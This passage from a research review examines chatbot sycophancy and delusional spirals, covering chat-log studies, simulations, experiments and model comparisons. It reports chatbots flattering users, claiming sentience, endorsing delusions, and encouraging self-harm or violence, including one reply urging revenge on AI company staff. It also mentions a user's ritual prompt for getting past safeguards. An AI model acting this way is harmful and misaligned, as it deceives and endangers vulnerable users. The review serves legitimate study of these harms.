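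The study has no comparison group, so it cannot rule out that chatbots say such things in more than a third of ordinary conversations, though that is hard to believe. Logs from equally heavy users who never became deluded would help a great deal. If chatbots flattered those users just as often, flattery alone could not explain why these 19 users became deluded.

#### Claims of consciousness

Chatbots claimed or implied that they were sentient in 21.2 percent of their messages, and did so at least once in 18 of the 19 logs. All 19 users treated the chatbot as sentient at some point. Users and chatbots discussed AI sentience at length in about half of the logs, and pseudoscientific theories such as faster-than-light travel in about half. These beliefs often reinforced each other when users, like Brooks, thought a conscious machine was helping them make discoveries.

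Some cases began with fiction. A participant who started by writing stories with a chatbot came to believe that it was a sentient version of one of the characters. Brisson's relative had started with a book, and Small with screenplays. A chatbot is supposed to play along with a story, but problems start when it continues after the user has stopped treating the story as fiction.

Users also contributed a good deal. One asked a chatbot for a ritual message that would preserve its personality despite the company's safeguards, then pasted the message into one conversation after another and kept refining it. The chatbot told him that he had built a "symbolic consciousness scaffolding." Across the logs, chatbots were 3.9 times more likely to claim or imply sentience in the three messages after a user expressed romantic interest. This evidence fits the idea of a spiral better than the idea of a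 chatbot acting on a passive victim.

#### Flattery and longer conversations

The team also tested whether certain messages tend to come before longer conversations. For each message, it predicted the number of messages still to come, R, with a model of roughly this form:

ln(R) = a + bC + dP

Here C is 1 if the message has a given code and 0 if it does not, and P is the message's position in the conversation. If b is near 0.69, the rest of the conversation is twice as long when the code is present. When the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was more than twice as long. When the chatbot claimed to be sentient, it was apparently more than 50 percent longer. Grand significance was also among the codes most strongly linked to length.

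An infatuated user will both talk for longer and draw out more declarations of love, so this link could appear even if the chatbot's words had no effect on the length of the conversation. The result therefore doesn't establish that companies use flattery to keep people talking. Moore and colleagues accept that these messages could "promote or result from" overuse. Moore was similarly careful with Harrison Dupré, saying that chatbots "seem to encourage, or at least play a role in" these spirals.

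#### Responses to users in crisis

The researchers confirmed 69 messages in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. Chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4 percent of cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9 percent. One participant died by suicide while messaging a chatbot.

The responses to violent thoughts were worse. According to the study's introduction and a chart caption, chatbots encouraged users in a third of cases, and the caption adds that they discouraged violence in only 16.7 percent. The text elsewhere gives 17 percent for encouragement, probably because someone confused the two figures. In one exchange, a user wanted to kill employees of an AI company that he believed had killed his AI girlfriend. The chatbot suggested that he try to resurrect her first and take revenge afterward if he still wanted to.

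#### Which models the participants used

Where the team could identify the model, 81 percent of chats were with GPT-4o and 11.8 percent with GPT-5. It could not identify the model for nine of the 19 participants. The study is therefore mostly about GPT-4o, which OpenAI had removed from ChatGPT by the time the results came out. GPT-5 also showed sycophancy and delusional content in these logs, but the team had too little data to say whether it was any better than GPT-4o.

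## 2026: experiments on flattery and the dispute over who is at risk

Researchers can't tell from chat logs what would have happened if a chatbot had flattered its user less, so they have to vary the flattery themselves. Several teams did this in 2026, using simulated users, paid volunteers and replayed conversations. None tried to make a healthy person delusional, which would be unethical, so none of the experiments reproduced what Brisson describes.

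### A perfectly rational user and a flattering bot

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated conversations between a chatbot and a user who reasons without error. The user wants to know something, such as whether vaccines are safe, and starts at even odds. In each round she voices an opinion chosen at random, with odds that match her current belief, so if she is 70 percent sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so 70 percent of the time.

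The bot then looks at two pieces of evidence, each of which points toward the truth with probability 3/5 and otherwise away from it. In each round, the bot flatters with probability π and is otherwise impartial. If it is impartial, it picks one piece at random and reports it honestly. If it flatters, it reports whatever best supports the opinion the user has just voiced, inventing evidence if necessary. The user assumes the bot is always impartial and updates her belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

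With these settings, each reply in favor of a belief multiplies its odds by (3/5)/(2/5), or 1.5. For example, if a user at even odds got ten agreeing replies in a row and treated each as independent evidence, her odds would rise to 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, making her about 98 percent sure. Two more agreeing replies would take her past 99 percent, the level at which the researchers count a false belief as a "catastrophic" spiral. In the simulation this usually takes longer, because a user at even odds voices both opinions and the replies partly cancel out. But once she leans one way, she voices that opinion more often, gets more support for it and leans further.

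The researchers ran 10,000 conversations of up to 100 rounds at each level of π. With an impartial bot, users almost never became certain of the falsehood (the settings imply a chance below 1 percent). When the bot always flattered, half of the users became certain of it, because they received no honest evidence and were as likely to settle on the false belief as on the true one. Even when the bot flattered only 10 percent of the time (π = 0.1), the rate was significantly higher than with the impartial bot.

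In the simulation, curing the hallucination that Brisson complains about would also help a good deal, but it would not solve the problem. Chandra and colleagues built another bot that invented claims at random, whatever the user had said. It also caused spirals, but fewer than the flattering bot at every level of π above zero. They then built a flattering bot that could only choose the true fact the user would like best. This bot did less harm, but the rate of spirals still rose with π. At least one of its two pieces of evidence points away from the truth 64 percent of the time (1 − 0.6²), so it can usually find a true fact that supports a user's false belief.

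### Whether warnings would help

Brisson blames much of the harm on a lack of education about AI. To test whether a warning helps, Chandra and colleagues told the user that the bot might flatter her and let her work out how often it did. Spirals became much rarer, but they stayed above the baseline when π was between 0.1 and 0.5. At higher levels, the flattery was so obvious that she discounted what the bot said. The bot that flattered by selecting true facts misled warned users more than the one that made things up, probably because selective truth is harder to detect.

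The researchers conclude that awareness campaigns would reduce the problem without eliminating it. That supports Brisson's request, but the simulated user knows exactly how a flattering bot chooses its words and never forgets it, which is far more than any campaign could achieve. Real users do worse. Allan Brooks and Eugene Torres, an accountant who came to believe he was trapped in a false universe, both suspected their chatbots of flattery, but their delusions continued to deepen.

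The model also leaves out most of a real person's circumstances. The simulated user gets information only from the bot, so no friend or newspaper can contradict it. She starts out thinking the false claim is as likely to be true as not, whereas few people would give even odds that they had overturned physics, and users who start closer to the truth spiral less often. She is also not delusional in the clinical sense, because enough honest evidence would change her mind. The simulation therefore shows that flattery can make a user confidently wrong even when she reasons correctly, but not how often this happens. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026) adds users' biases and their love of flattery to the mathematics, and its model can settle into either an objective or a delusional opinion.

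### Experiments with people

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, tested a similar mechanism on 557 people recruited online. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to guess the rule behind them, which was that all three were even. Over three rounds, they told a chatbot running on GPT-5.1 what they thought the rule was and how sure they were, and it gave them new sequences. Someone who guesses "numbers rising by two" learns very little from 8-10-12, which fits that guess, but a lot from 2-8-14, which doesn't.

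When the chatbot used random sequences of even numbers, 29.5 percent of participants found the rule. Only 5.9 percent did with the chatbot's default behavior, yet participants in that group became more confident. That rate was close to the 8.4 percent for a chatbot instructed to confirm each guess. With a chatbot told to praise participants enthusiastically, 11.8 percent found the rule, so the choice of examples may have hindered people more than the compliments did. The task took most people about five minutes, and they had little at stake in finding a rule about even numbers.

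In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science* in March 2026, Cheng, Lee and colleagues compared 11 models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often. When given Reddit posts by people the community had judged to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51 percent of the time.

They then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In the most realistic, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a flattering or a non-flattering chatbot for eight turns. Those who got the flattering one felt about 25 percent more "in the right," were about 10 percent less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship, and trusted the chatbot more. In another experiment, telling participants that a reply came from an AI did not significantly weaken the effect.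 That is discouraging for simple labels, although telling people a reply came from an AI does not warn them about flattery.

The study is good evidence that flattery by itself changes people's judgment, because the researchers controlled which kind of reply each participant got. The effect held after they accounted for demographics and personality, so in this limited sense Brisson is nearly right that it can happen to anyone. But the study did not measure delusion. Feeling vindicated after a quarrel is ordinary, and a person can get over it. It remains unproven that a small shift in self-righteousness can lead to psychiatric hospitalization.

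His claim about isolation also gets some support. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) followed people who repeatedly discussed personal dilemmas with a chatbot, and found the effect its title describes. When participants could choose, most picked the sycophantic version because they found it easy to talk to and felt understood, not because it gave better advice.

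### How chatbots respond to delusional users

In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) examined the chatbots rather than the users. The team included Zeynep Tüfekci, who works with Brisson's group. The researchers tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 both in ChatGPT and through the programming interface that developers use. In 56 conversations of 20 turns each, another AI model played a user interested in conspiracies, fringe science or grandiose ideas. Two research assistants graded every reply for four good behaviors, such as pushback, and four bad ones, such as flattery and reinforcing delusions.

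In ChatGPT, GPT-4o scored about three times as high as GPT-5 on bad behavior, though GPT-5 still flattered the user nearly once per turn. The two models suggested outside help about equally often. GPT-4o did so mostly near the start, while GPT-5 did so more as the conversation went on, when a deteriorating user would need it.

When tested through the programming interface instead of ChatGPT, GPT-4o behaved nearly twice as badly and GPT-5 somewhat better. In August 2025, GPT-5 showed roughly ten times more bad behavior than good through the interface, but by October that ratio had roughly reversed. Most researchers test models through the interface because it is cheaper, so their figures may not match what users get.

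Twenty turns is also very short compared with Brooks's million words. Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026), in *"AI Psychosis" in Context*, used a longer conversation in which a researcher played "Lee," a depressed, withdrawn man who comes to believe that reality is a computer simulation. They tested five models with none of this conversation, its first 50 turns or all 116 as context. "Lee" then asked for things such as help hiding his beliefs from his psychiatrist. Human raters scored each reply from 0 to 3 on several kinds of risk and safety, without knowing which model had written it.

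| Model | Average risk | Average safety |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.91 | 0.33 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.60 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o | 1.51 | 0.37 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.26 | 2.41 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.12 | 2.35 |

GPT-4o's risk score rose from 0.77 with no conversation history to 1.50 with half the history and 2.12 with all of it. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant became safer as the history grew. The team used a single invented conversation and collected only one reply per model for each question and amount of history, but the gap between the two groups of models is too large to dismiss.

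This test used the original GPT-4o of May 2024, which long predates the update that OpenAI withdrew. The test therefore helps explain how Brisson's relative could have become deluded in March 2025. In a long enough conversation, a chatbot can go along with a delusion without being conspicuously flattering. Nicholls and colleagues scored praise separately from acceptance of the user's beliefs, and praise did not consistently rise and fall with risk. GPT-4o's praise was mild and its tone was the least warm of the five, yet it readily accepted what "Lee" believed.

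Sympathy can go wrong in the same way. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) found that 73 to 81 percent of open-source models' validating replies in delusional conversations were unsafe, compared with 28 to 38 percent in matched conversations about distress alone. With deluded users, the models tended to endorse the belief along with the feeling.

### Newer models

In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on real conversations from 18 of the users whose logs the Stanford-led team had collected earlier. They gave each model 589 stretches of conversation, usually about 20 messages long, and had it write its own reply at every point where the original chatbot had answered. GPT-5.1 then judged whether each reply showed a given behavior. The table shows how often each model's replies did so in conversations chosen because the original chatbot had behaved that way.

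| Model | Affirms the user | Endorses a delusion | Claims or implies sentience | Discourages self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.6% | 36.7% | 45.4% | 30.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 61.7% | 1.2% | 13.9% | 70.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 73.8% | 12.3% | 27.3% | 47.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.8% | 32.1% | 50.2% | 37.4% |
| Grok 4.20 | 76.6% | 62.3% | 66.2% | 37.4% |

GPT-5.4 still affirmed users in most of its replies but almost never endorsed a delusion. Developers can apparently remove the more dangerous kind of agreement and keep much of the pleasantness, which weakens the idea that users must choose between a friendly chatbot and a safe one. But Grok 4.20 did worse than GPT-4o on both delusions and sentience, so newer models are not reliably safer across companies.

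Even GPT-5.4 did worse in longer conversations. When the researchers added another 350 messages from the original conversation before the test, the rate at which it failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0 to 41.1 percent. Nicholls and colleagues had found the opposite pattern in GPT-5.2 Instant. Their invented conversation builds steadily toward an obvious crisis, which may be easier for a model to recognize than a crisis in the less orderly conversations of real users.

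The companies' own reports are more recent but less specific. In October 2025 OpenAI added a standing test of how its models respond to signs of isolated delusions, psychosis or mania, which partly answers Steven Adler's complaint that it had not been checking for such problems. It built the test from cases that its models had handled badly, so the scores do not represent everyday use. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra responded more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to challenging requests, including some where the danger is apparent only from the wider context.

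Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6, but slightly more prone to "wet blanket" replies that discourage or lecture the user. For the later Claude Mythos 5.1, it reported mixed results on a set of safety tests that included user wellbeing. Good scores in such broad categories do not show how a model would treat someone who has been talking with it about its soul for three weeks.

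### Who is at risk

Psychiatrists have generally been more cautious than Brisson about who is at risk. Joseph Pierre, a psychiatrist at the University of California, San Francisco, considers these cases rare and more likely in people who already have mental health problems. Sleep loss, stimulants, mania and isolation make the cause harder to identify, because each can contribute to a delusion without any chatbot and can also keep a person chatting late into the night. Someone in the early stages of mania may hardly sleep, feel brilliant and talk to anything that answers. His chat logs could look exactly like those of someone whose delusion ChatGPT had started.

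Yet Pierre and colleagues also described a new case in detail in *"You're Not Crazy"* (2025). A 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis or mania came to believe that she was communicating with her dead brother through a chatbot, which encouraged the idea and assured her that she wasn't crazy. She was taking prescription stimulants for ADHD and had recently gone without sleep. She recovered after a hospital stay and antipsychotic medication. The psychosis returned three months later, after she had stopped the medication, resumed the stimulants and continued to use chatbots heavily. The case shows that a first episode of psychosis can occur alongside heavy chatbot use, but with so many risk factors present, nobody can say how much the chatbot contributed.

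The largest set of cases comes from Brisson's own group, the Human Line Project. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) covers 185 reports that people sent to the group between August 2025 and February 2026. Brisson is a co-author, but researchers at King's College London coded and analyzed the reports. Clinicians judged that 102 of them, or 55 percent, described delusions.

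Both sides of the dispute can cite the study. Raters suspected a first mental illness in 44.9 percent of reports and the worsening of an existing one in only 11.4 percent. But they often disagreed about which cases were new (Cohen's kappa was 0.35), and they had no medical records to check.

Overall, 32.4 percent of reports mentioned a previous psychiatric diagnosis, but this figure is also easy to misread, because about half the reports came from relatives, partners and friends, whose form didn't ask about diagnoses. Among people who wrote about themselves, 54.7 percent mentioned a diagnosis, though only 8.4 percent mentioned a psychotic disorder. Many of those affected therefore had a psychiatric history, but usually not one that would have identified them as likely to become psychotic.

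Brisson and Pierre could both be largely right. Suppose, for illustration, that 5 percent of users are vulnerable and face 20 times the risk of everyone else. They would account for about 51 percent of cases (0.05 × 20 = 1, against 0.95 × 1 = 0.95). The other 49 percent of cases would be people with no known vulnerability, so a support group would meet such people often, even though the risk to each user without a known vulnerability was small.

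### Cause, amplifier or one feature among several

If flattery alone caused these delusions, cases should have risen when chatbots became more flattering. Morrin and colleagues found that most dated harms began between April and September 2025, when GPT-4o was most criticized. This cluster is at most suggestive, because only 86 reports gave a usable date, more people were using chatbots, and the group's form went online that August, when episodes from the spring and summer were still recent. Raters also found a clear description of the chatbot validating the person's beliefs in only 49 percent of the delusional cases, although short questionnaire answers may have left it out.

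The evidence fits better with chatbots worsening delusions than with chatbots starting them. An illness may begin with lost sleep or a manic mood, and a chatbot that accepts every new idea can then make the resulting belief more elaborate and harder to give up. This would explain why Pierre's patient had so many risk factors and why most heavy users of the same chatbot are unharmed. The explanation is hard to disprove, though, because a doctor can nearly always find some earlier strain in a patient's life. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) also treats a causal relationship as not yet established.

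Chatbots may amplify delusions through more than flattery. Belief in AI consciousness was the most common theme in the delusional reports, at 46 percent, and companionship was the most common reason for using a chatbot. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues estimated that an extra 100 messages of history raised delusional content by about 4 percentage points and expressions of attachment or romance by about 6, while the effect on sycophancy was indistinguishable from zero. If that holds more widely, long conversations become dangerous partly because the chatbot acts more like a conscious companion, even if it doesn't flatter the user more. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) makes the related criticism that accounts based on sycophancy focus too much on how chatbots confirm particular beliefs.

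Memory is the hardest of these features to judge. It rolled out across ChatGPT in the same spring as the flattering update, so their effects cannot be separated by date. The experiments help little because Kirgis and colleagues used temporary chats and *DelusionEval* replays conversations without a memory system.
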